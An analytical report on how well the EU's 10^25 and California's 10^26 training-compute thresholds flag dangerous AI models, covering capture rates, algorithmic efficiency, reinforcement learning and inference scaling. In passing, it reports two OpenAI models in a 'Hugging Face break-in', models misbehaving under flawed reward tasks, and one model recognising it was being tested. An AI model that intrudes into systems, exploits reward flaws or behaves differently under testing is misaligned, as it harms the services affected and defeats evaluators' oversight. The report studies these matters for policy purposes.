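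Only two of the eight models on the list have published estimates of their training compute, both from Epoch AI. It estimates that Claude Opus 4 used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, reasoning that the model was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and might be comparable in scale to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Its estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-5 would be above the American threshold if the true figure were just over 50% higher.

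Epoch AI also stresses that its GPT-5 comparison counts only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and much of that went on experiments. Those experiments probably made GPT-5 more expensive to develop than GPT-4.5 overall. The European threshold leaves out such experiments, so most of this difference would not count towards it.

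No developer has published the total training compute for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex, Mythos Preview, Astra or the models in the Hugging Face break-in. All of them very probably used more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model in the months before ChatGPT agent, exceeded that level, and the later models came from companies with far more hardware. We don't know whether any of them exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

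### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gave outsiders figures to check their guesses against. He was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that laboratories set common limits based on such figures. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases considerably fewer.

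Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same statement on X. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays his clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Without that clarification, the figure would have been hard to compare with SB 53's threshold, which also includes reinforcement learning.

Neither Kaplan nor McCandlish named a model, which limits what anyone can infer. Anthropic released several Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that year, and they could make up most of the total even if every Mythos and Fable model was above 10^26. But at least some of the models below 10^26 must have advanced the frontier. Opus 5.5 is one candidate, because it scored 177.4 on Anthropic's internal index in September, against 174.6 for August's Fable 5.1, according to 机器之心.

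Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes, read the statement differently in a reply to backslashN. He thinks that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 could be above the threshold, and that some models in the Opus 4 series and possibly Opus 5 are below it. If he is right, the threshold caught Mythos Preview.

Anthropic wants California to lower its threshold to 10^25, and the disclosure helps its case. But IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's view that the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he thinks it trains more efficiently and so has more models between 10^25 and 10^26. His remark also suggests that most of the Claude models below 10^26 are still above 10^25. He acknowledged that publishing the information has a competitive downside, and there is no obvious reason to doubt the disclosure.

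The disclosure makes some earlier outside estimates look too high. Nesov had guessed that models in the Opus 4 series had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. That gives 7.8 × 10^13 tokens, and

6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

He now suggests about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 2.7 × 10^13 tokens:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

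Nesov's total falls by a factor of four because he halves the number of chips, from about 50,000 Nvidia H100s to 25,000, and now assumes that Anthropic used 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed of 8-bit arithmetic on those chips. He chose the new numbers to fit the disclosure, so they aren't independent evidence for it. The revision does show that an outsider's estimate can be off by a factor of four even after careful work on prices and hardware.

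The statement doesn't cover Claude Opus 4, which came out in 2025, but it weakens Epoch AI's speculative estimate that the model's training compute was 1.5 × 10^26. If Anthropic's later Opus models stayed below 10^26, Opus 4 probably did too, unless the company used less compute to train the later ones. Opus 4 had looked like the first dangerous model above the American threshold, but now it seems more likely to have fallen below it.

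### Large models with no finding of danger

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the best-documented false alarm at the European threshold, because Anthropic tested it and concluded that it did not need stronger safeguards. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26, based on Anthropic's comments about the model's cost. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B are weaker examples, because the main evidence that they are harmless is the lack of a known disaster.

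GPT-4.5, from February 2025, is another false alarm for the 10^25 threshold, because OpenAI rated it only "Medium" for biological risk and "Low" for cybersecurity. It is unclear whether it also crossed 10^26. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 puts it at 6.4 × 10^25, inferred from benchmark scores. But Epoch AI later concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and its estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25, so these three claims can't all be right. The old figure for GPT-4.5 is probably too low, and multiplying it by 2.2, the method's average error, gives 1.4 × 10^26.

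Grok-3, from xAI, is the clearest candidate for a false alarm at the American threshold. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and grades the estimate as high-precision. No developer, government or incident report seems to have linked the model to a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack. It also wasn't especially capable. On Epoch AI's capability index, it scores 138.7, compared with 146.8 for o3 and 150.0 for GPT-5. DeepSeek-R1 scores 139.3 with less than a hundredth of the compute, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. However, xAI published little about safety tests on Grok-3, so the lack of reported danger may reflect a lack of testing.

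Grok 4, trained with about 5 × 10^26 operations, could reasonably count as either a capture or a false alarm. In its model card, xAI reported that Grok 4 outperformed human experts on some tests of biological knowledge. It also described filters that block requests about biological and chemical weapons, similar to the precautions that Anthropic and OpenAI took. But xAI did not say that the model had reached a defined level of danger.

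### The models against both thresholds

In the table, "capture" includes models whose only finding is precautionary. The compute figures are estimates, except the total for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

| Model and date | Evidence of danger | Training compute | 10^25 threshold | 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Biology safeguards, as a precaution | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative and probably too high | Capture | Unknown, probably a miss |
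| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Biology safeguards, as a precaution | Unknown | Probable capture | Unknown |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Biology safeguards, as a precaution | 6.6 × 10^25 | Capture | Probable miss |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Cybersecurity safeguards, as a precaution | Unknown | Probable capture | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Restricted release; British government test | Unknown | Probable capture | Unknown |
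| Two OpenAI models (July 2026) | Hugging Face break-in | Unknown | Probable captures | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Developer's "Critical" rating | Unknown | Probable capture | Unknown |
| GLM 5.3 (tested by November 2026) | Private research group's test | Unknown; 6.8 × 10^24 for GLM-5 | Possible miss | Probable miss |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | None known | 2.1 × 10^25 | Probable false alarm | Below, no finding |
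| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | None known | 3.8 × 10^25, disclosed by Meta | Probable false alarm | Below, no finding |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | Weak safeguards in later versions, no serious capability found | 3.3 × 10^24, from disclosed size and data | Below, no finding | Below, no finding |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Developer ruled out need for safeguards | 3.4 × 10^25 | False alarm | Below, no finding |
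| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Developer rated it below "High" | 6.4 × 10^25, probably too low | False alarm | Unknown |
| Grok-3 (February 2025) | None known | 4.6 × 10^26 | Probable false alarm | Probable false alarm |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Strong biology scores; filters | 5 × 10^26 | Unknown | Unknown |

### The capture rates

Excluding GLM 5.3 and Grok 4, the table lists eight dangerous models. Most were the first of their kind, so the list is far from complete. Only four were classed as dangerous for more than precautionary reasons: Mythos Preview, Astra and the two models in the Hugging Face break-in.

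The capture rate for the European threshold is probably close to 100%. Only Opus 4 and GPT-5 have estimates above 10^25, so the rate would be 2 ÷ 8, or 25%, if every model without an estimate were below the threshold. That is very unlikely, because those are leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If GLM 5.3 counts as dangerous and is below the threshold, the rate falls to 8 ÷ 9, or 89%, assuming the other eight models are above it.

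The capture rate might be lower still, because nobody has tested Chinese open-weight models as hard as American ones. On Epoch AI's index, Opus 4 scores 143.1, Kimi K2 Thinking 145.1, and a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B 145.3. The last two come from base models trained with less than half the compute of the European threshold. If they were as dangerous as Anthropic feared Opus 4 might be, the capture rate would be 8 ÷ 11, or 73%. But a high general score doesn't show that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's o4-mini, which Epoch AI thinks was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, also outscored Opus 4, yet OpenAI's own tests put it below the High level.

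We know little about the American threshold's capture rate. GPT-5 is probably a miss and none of the other seven models has a reliable compute figure, so the threshold could have caught anywhere from 0 to 7 of the 8 (0% to 88%). For the four stronger cases alone, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If Grok 4 were also counted as dangerous, the threshold would have caught at least one of nine.

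Nesov suspects that Mythos Preview was above the 10^26 threshold, and Astra probably was too, since Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. If both were above it and the four precautionary cases were below it, the capture rate would be 25%, or 50% if the two models that broke into Hugging Face were also above it. Either rate would be poor for a threshold meant mainly to alert governments to dangerous models, but a single disclosure from OpenAI could change this rough estimate a lot.

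Defenders of a threshold might claim that the first model to show each dangerous ability was above it or, more strongly, that nearly all dangerous models are. So far as anyone can tell, the first claim is true of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The second depends on open-weight models that few people have tested properly. Even the first claim is doubtful for the 10^26 threshold, because Opus 4, the first model for which a developer could not rule out a need for stronger biology safeguards, was probably below it.

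### How many models above the thresholds were dangerous

Precision, the share of models above a threshold that are dangerous, is low for the 10^25 threshold. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list from mid-2025, only Opus 4 had one of the three marks by then, so precision was 3%. It would be 2% if the 22 models that Epoch AI couldn't rule out were also above the threshold, and zero if Opus 4's safeguards were unnecessary.

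By late 2026 precision had probably improved. Kumar and Manning forecast between 51 and 119 models above 10^25 by the end of the year, which would put precision between 3% (four dangerous models among 119) and 16% (eight among 51). Even the higher figure may be too low, because the list leaves out successors such as Fable 5.2 that probably share the abilities of Mythos Preview. With precision in this range, the European threshold is worth having only if the benefit of examining a dangerous model is many times greater than the burden of examining a harmless one.

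Grok-3, Grok 4 and Opus 4 are the only models from before August 2025 that are serious candidates for having exceeded the 10^26 threshold. Precision, the share of models above the threshold that were dangerous, was zero if Opus 4 was below it and Grok 4 was harmless. It was two in three if Opus 4 was above the threshold and both Opus 4 and Grok 4 were dangerous. There seems to be no reliable count of models above the threshold for 2026, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that forecasts of about 24 by the end of that year were too high.

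### Too early or too late

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists GPT-4 as the first model trained on the scale of 10^25 operations. Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model in its records above 10^26. The table compares these models' dates with those of Opus 4, the first precautionary case, and Mythos Preview, the first model that both its developer and a government evaluator found dangerous.

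| Threshold | First crossed | Time until the first precaution (May 2025) | Time until the first firm finding (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 26 months | 37 months |
| 10^26 | Grok-3, February 2025 | 3 months | 14 months |

The European threshold was two to three years early. Some lead time helps regulators learn how to examine models before a dangerous one arrives, but more than 30 models crossed the threshold before any developer raised its safeguards. The gap may look longer than it was, because evaluators in 2023 had weaker tests and tools and could have overlooked abilities that a later test would have found.

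The American threshold was much better timed, since a model first crossed it just as developers were starting to worry about biological weapons. But that model was Grok-3, and the threshold missed GPT-5, which OpenAI did treat as a possible danger and which took about a seventh as much compute as Grok-3.

No publicly known model trained with more than 10^26 operations came out while the federal reporting rule was in force. President Trump revoked the rule a month before xAI released Grok-3, though xAI may still have had to report the training run, because the rule also covered models in development. California's law took effect almost a year later, when Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were already in use.

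GPT-5 came out five days after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, so OpenAI had to comply from the start. Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent were already on the market, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply.

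## Whether better algorithms and reinforcement learning broke the link between compute and capability

GPT-5 scored well above Grok-3 on Epoch AI's capability index with about a seventh of the training compute, which is a problem for any law that uses compute to judge what a model can do. The usual explanations are better algorithms and reinforcement learning for reasoning. If these methods only reduce the compute needed for a given ability, governments can lower the thresholds, but no change to the thresholds will help if compute no longer predicts ability at all.

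### How reinforcement learning for reasoning works

Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model and trains it to solve problems:

1. The developer collects difficult problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts at each problem, with a long chain of reasoning before each answer.
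3. A program, or a separate reward model, scores the attempts.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the reasoning in successful attempts more likely and the reasoning in failed attempts less likely.
5. The adjusted model attempts more problems, and the cycle repeats.

Reinforcement learning can train a model without anyone writing out the correct reasoning. But it depends on a good pretrained model, because it can only reinforce successes that the model already produces now and then.

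It can be very cheap. Epoch AI worked out the cost for Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. Microsoft ran 90 rounds of 64 problems with eight attempts at each, or 46,080 attempts. If an attempt averaged 10,000 tokens, the total was

6 × (1.4 × 10^10) × (4.6 × 10^8) ≈ 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP

That is less than 0.01% of the pretraining compute. However, Phi-4-reasoning had first learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's o3-mini, so much of its ability came from a model that had already been through this kind of training.

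DeepSeek-R1 is a better guide to the full cost. Epoch AI estimates that its reasoning stage took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of the pretraining compute for DeepSeek-V3, and generated about 2 trillion tokens. The estimate fits a cost of eight operations per active parameter for each token, two to write it and six to learn from it:

8 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

This is probably too high, because the 147,000 chip-hours DeepSeek reported for the reasoning stage allow only about 5.2 × 10^23 16-bit operations even at full speed. At 35% of peak speed, which V3's pretraining seems to have reached, the stage would have taken about 1.8 × 10^23 operations.

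### Why a small addition can raise capability so much

DeepSeek also trained an experimental version, R1-Zero. According to Epoch AI, its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's o1 shows a similar jump, scoring 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% against 50% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% extra compute, and that the same compute used for more pretraining would have changed the scores very little. OpenAI has not confirmed either guess. o1 also computes for longer on each question, so training alone doesn't explain the gain.

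Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model use it. A pretrained model may have read about every method that a problem requires and still fail to choose the right one or notice a mistake halfway through. Pretraining trains a model to predict all kinds of text, most of which has nothing to do with such failures, while reinforcement learning can train it directly to avoid them.

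The stage was also new, so developers could multiply a very small budget. In OpenAI's published charts, scores rise by roughly equal steps each time the compute for reinforcement learning grows tenfold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on this stage instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. Later steps cost far more. Take an invented model with 3 × 10^25 operations of pretraining:

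| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 3.01 × 10^25 | – |
| 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3% |
| 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 29% |
| 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 225% |

If each step adds about the same capability, a regulator who looks only at total compute would hardly notice the first step, while the last takes the model over the American threshold. Total compute therefore fails to reflect the gains from reinforcement learning mainly while developers use little compute for it.

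In an article written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI objects that the thresholds add up all operations as if each contributed equally. This did little harm when the EU drafted the AI Act, because pretraining then made up 90 to 99% of training compute. Epoch AI thinks regular updates to the thresholds could deal with better pretraining algorithms, but probably not with a change in which kinds of compute produce capability. The EU's count also leaves out reward models, although OpenAI researchers gave them much of the credit for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

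### Whether reinforcement learning caught up with pretraining

OpenAI appears to have used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, which it had released four months earlier. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that if tenfold increases continued every three to five months, reinforcement learning would use as much compute as the largest total training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. A shortage of suitable problems might slow it sooner.

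Capability did start to rise faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. That explanation fits the dates only roughly, since April 2024 was several months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

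No developer seems to have published the share of training compute that went to reinforcement learning in a leading model of 2026. If o1's reasoning stage took 6 × 10^23 operations, Epoch AI's figure for R1, then o3's took ten times as many, and two more tenfold increases would have brought the stage to 6 × 10^26 by early 2026. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models didn't reach that level, because Anthropic disclosed that they took fewer than 10^26 operations with reinforcement learning included. But reinforcement learning may still have used as much compute as pretraining in those models, since a model with 4 × 10^25 operations for each stage would stay below 10^26.

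Meanwhile, pretraining started to improve quickly again. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Since early 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times faster than in 2022 to 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026).

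The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. If the curve is right, the thresholds were introduced just before a period, ending in early 2026, when pretraining contributed unusually little to progress.

### Equal pretraining loss, unequal capability

Kaplan used these losses, and Anthropic's own, to show how much a measure of pretraining can miss. To calculate the loss, a developer takes the probability that the pretrained model gave to each token that actually came next:

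loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

OpenAI measured the loss on its own code. A loss of 0.904 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and 0.876 means about 42%. Kaplan notes that the result doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards.

The table gives the losses and scores from Kaplan's article as 机器之心 reports them. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) has the same scores for the OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. The last column is a partial check from outside Anthropic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) is the source for that column, and it combines results from 38 benchmarks into one scale.

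| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score | Ho and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 1.97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |

Losses can be compared only within each company. The three Sonnet models have practically the same loss, but their scores rise by more than ten points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on pretraining loss would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Both sets of scores rank the seven models in the same order, though the two sets rely on similar methods.

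Loss depends on training methods as well as compute. Better methods can lower it without extra operations, and an inefficient training run can use a lot of compute for little improvement. The table therefore shows that a measure of pretraining can rank models wrongly, but not how much compute separated them. GPT-4.5 probably took more compute than o3, since Epoch AI believes it took more than the later GPT-5, but OpenAI has not published totals for GPT-4.5 or o3. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the two effects.

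According to 机器之心, Kaplan considers total training compute a much worse guide to capability than pretraining loss, because algorithms have improved so quickly. He thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on a single training run. If he is right, the American threshold could eventually miss the most capable models.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress happens outside pretraining. Among open-weight reasoning models whose pretrained versions have the same loss, capability rises about half as fast (likely 35 to 75% as fast) as it does at the open-weight frontier. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to closed models, but it suggests that the gap between loss and capability also exists outside OpenAI and Anthropic.

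The balance between pretraining and reinforcement learning may also affect how a model behaves. Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which can amplify bad behaviour when a flawed scoring rule rewards it. He reports that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Among four Claude models that went through later training together, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less in automated tests. This evidence is preliminary, particularly because the best-behaved model, Fable 5.2, was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. If Kaplan is right, two models with the same total training compute could differ in how dangerous they are as well as in how capable they are.

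### The arithmetic of algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency has a simpler effect. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, then

compute needed after t years = compute needed at the start ÷ g^t

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a sixfold gain each year. A capability that once required 10^26 operations would then require

10^26 ÷ 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

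after two years, a little less than DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. The result depends heavily on g:

| Yearly gain | Needed after one year | After two years | After three years | Time to fall to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 | 30 months |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
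| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 13 months |

The first row matches the rate in LawAI's article, a doubling every nine months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a threefold annual gain, plus a 1.3-fold annual improvement in computation per dollar. Together, these would cut the cost of a given capability almost fourfold a year, so a regulator would have to monitor ever smaller training runs to keep catching it.

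Estimates vary partly because compute and algorithms improved together, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed. Ho and colleagues separate them with the equation

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. They estimated k from families of models that Meta trained in the same way at different sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain is therefore

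e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 5.9

The estimated yearly gain depends on k, and only three model families, with four models each, were suitable for estimating k. The Llama 2 family gives a fourfold yearly gain, the original Llama family fivefold and the Llama 3.1 family twentyfold. Allowing for statistical error, the range runs from 1 to 50. A value of 1 would mean no progress, so the range mostly reflects how little data there is. Ho and colleagues got a ninefold gain when they looked at the most efficient models of each period instead of the most capable.

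Studies also measure progress on different tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites tenfold gains every two to five years (roughly 1.6-fold to 3.2-fold a year) in areas such as image classification, game-playing and language modelling. Ho and colleagues count reasoning models as an algorithmic improvement. Their sixfold figure already includes some of the gain from reinforcement learning, so adding the two would count that part twice.

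### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which using only some of a model's parameters for each token might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations, but four times as efficient at 10^25.

The estimated gain from better algorithms also depends on the size of the training run used to measure it. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one, using new methods, with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company tried the new methods with only 10^25 operations, and the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, the gain would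 be only 2.5-fold, because some of the improvement depended on the larger run.

That is mildly reassuring about small developers, who may not get the full benefit of methods that large companies developed for runs of 10^26 operations. The compute needed for a dangerous ability may therefore fall more slowly than the table suggests, especially once it is far below 10^25 operations. Ho and colleagues assumed that the rate was the same at every scale because they didn't have enough data to test that assumption.

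According to IT之家, McCandlish expects capability to improve faster as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

### What more compute still buys

When the method stays the same, more compute still produces a more capable model. With Ho and colleagues' average k of 0.168, ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 points on their scale. That is roughly 70% of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

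On the same numbers, fourfold yearly growth in training compute adds 0.168 × ln 4 ≈ 0.23 points a year, and better methods add about 0.30. Compute would then account for roughly 40% of the yearly gain, or slightly more. Kaplan thinks algorithms have contributed a larger share than this implies in recent years, and the uncertainty about k is large enough that he could be right.

Kaplan also ranks compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But the European count excludes research experiments, so a company can use an enormous amount of compute to find a better method and then train a model with relatively little. Kaplan's point is therefore a better argument for selecting companies by their total compute or research spending than for selecting models by their training compute.

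Epoch AI still expects the most advanced capabilities to come from the developers that spend the most on compute. This is probably true as a tendency, but the developers of Grok-3 and DeepSeek-R1 used methods of very different quality, even though the two models came out within weeks of each other.

The link between compute and capability has not fully broken. More compute still helps any developer that keeps its methods fixed, and the largest runs are still a reasonable place to look for new abilities. But the compute needed to produce a given danger keeps falling, and it differs between developers. If a danger required 10^26 operations in October 2023, a threefold yearly efficiency gain would have reduced that to 3.7 × 10^24 by October 2026, and a sixfold gain to 4.6 × 10^23. The lower figure is less than five times the European Commission's 10^23 mark for general-purpose models. A threshold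 that low might still catch the danger, but it would also cover many ordinary models.

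## Whether longer computation at run time carries models past the thresholds

A lower threshold would still leave out the computation a model does after training. This inference-time compute can make a weaker model perform like a stronger one, at least on some tasks, so a model could stay below a threshold and still do what legislators expected only of models above it. Most measurements of this effect come from hacking tests.

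### How a finished model uses more compute

The simplest way to use more compute is to let the model reason for longer, which gives it more chances to break down the problem or correct a mistake. When a task involves more text than the model can read at once, the model can replace its earlier work with a summary and continue.

A user can also run the model many times and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

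chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Repeated attempts help only if somebody can tell which one worked. A hacker finds out quickly, because the model either gets into the system or doesn't, but someone following a model's instructions in a laboratory may not find out for weeks. Repeated attempts also don't help with a task that the model can never complete.

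Teams of agents both work longer and make more attempts. One copy of a model divides up a job and hands the parts to other copies, which search the web or run code and report back. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, notes that a single task can involve hundreds of calls to the model and warns that the total can far exceed the compute used in training.

None of this enters the training total, because using a model doesn't change its parameters. The European count includes a model's output only when a developer trains on it. Adding run-time compute to the total would hardly help, because the amounts are so small by comparison. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a task of 100 million tokens on a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take roughly

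2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 10^8 ≈ 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP

About 450,000 such tasks would use as much compute as V3's pretraining. Caparelli Piochi's warning is therefore plausible for all users' combined use of a model, but not for a single attack. A useful rule would have to convert run-time compute into the amount of training compute it replaces.

### Ord's argument and his repair

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for this conversion. It works in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

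effective training compute = orders of training compute + 0.7 × orders of extra inference compute

Under the rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times its usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), which Ord rounds to 10^27. Its training compute would be well below the European threshold, but it would perform like a model well above the American one. Ord suggests that someone could use 100,000 times the normal inference compute on a few important tasks and the normal amount on everything else.

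Ord's main caveat is that the gains from more run-time compute often level off. A model as capable as GPT-4 might not make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase. He expected better methods to raise this limit, and pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. But o3 was also a better model, so this comparison doesn't show how much extra compute would have helped o1-mini.

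Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps at 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. The lower threshold would have covered DeepSeek-R1, but Ord admits that adding it would make the law more complicated and the boundary less clear. The proposal is also slightly dated, since developers now train most leading models to reason. The lower threshold would apply to nearly all of them, so the higher one would make little difference.

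That October, Ord (2025) took a milder view in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. He writes that governments need not abandon training thresholds, because models with a lot of training compute also benefit from extra run-time compute, and the most capable models will probably still use a lot of compute. This is a good argument for using a threshold to find the most capable model. It is a weaker argument for using one to catch a fixed level of danger, which a less capable model might reach with enough run-time compute.

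### How much training compute inference can replace

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Their example is a model trained with 10^24 operations that normally uses about 10^11 per request. (A model of this size needs roughly that many for a single token, so the multiples matter more than the starting figure.) With 1,000 times as much inference compute, the model would use 10^14 operations per request and perform like one trained with 10^26. Gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times the usual inference compute might replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

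They would treat a model as over a threshold once its extra inference was equivalent to enough additional training compute. Their worked example, which they call "purely illustrative", raises the compute per request from 10^11 to 10^15. They count this as three orders of magnitude, but it is four. Later writers have repeated the comparison between 10^24 and 10^26, but no measurement seems to show a particular model making that jump.

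Caparelli Piochi offers DeepSeek-R1 as a real case of inference making up for a lack of training, because it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after only about 3.5 × 10^24 operations of training. However, o1 also reasons at length before it answers, so R1's success is better evidence that DeepSeek had efficient training methods.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses public benchmark results to test how much computation at run time can substitute for computation in training. Ruiloba Portilla did the work as a fellow with the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, but it doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed about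 111,000 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million.

That is a 14-fold difference, although Ruiloba Portilla gives it as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25-fold. Either figure is close to Ord's rule of thumb. The disagreement is about how far computation at run time can replace training compute. Ruiloba Portilla finds that scores level off in every period and that models with more training compute score higher at any given number of tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, scored higher on every benchmark compared. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token, though the smaller model gained more on some easier benchmarks.

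Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds remain useful but should account for gains from inference. But the analysis relies on estimates of training compute for most closed models and leaves out repeated attempts, which may be the cheapest way to improve a weak model's results.

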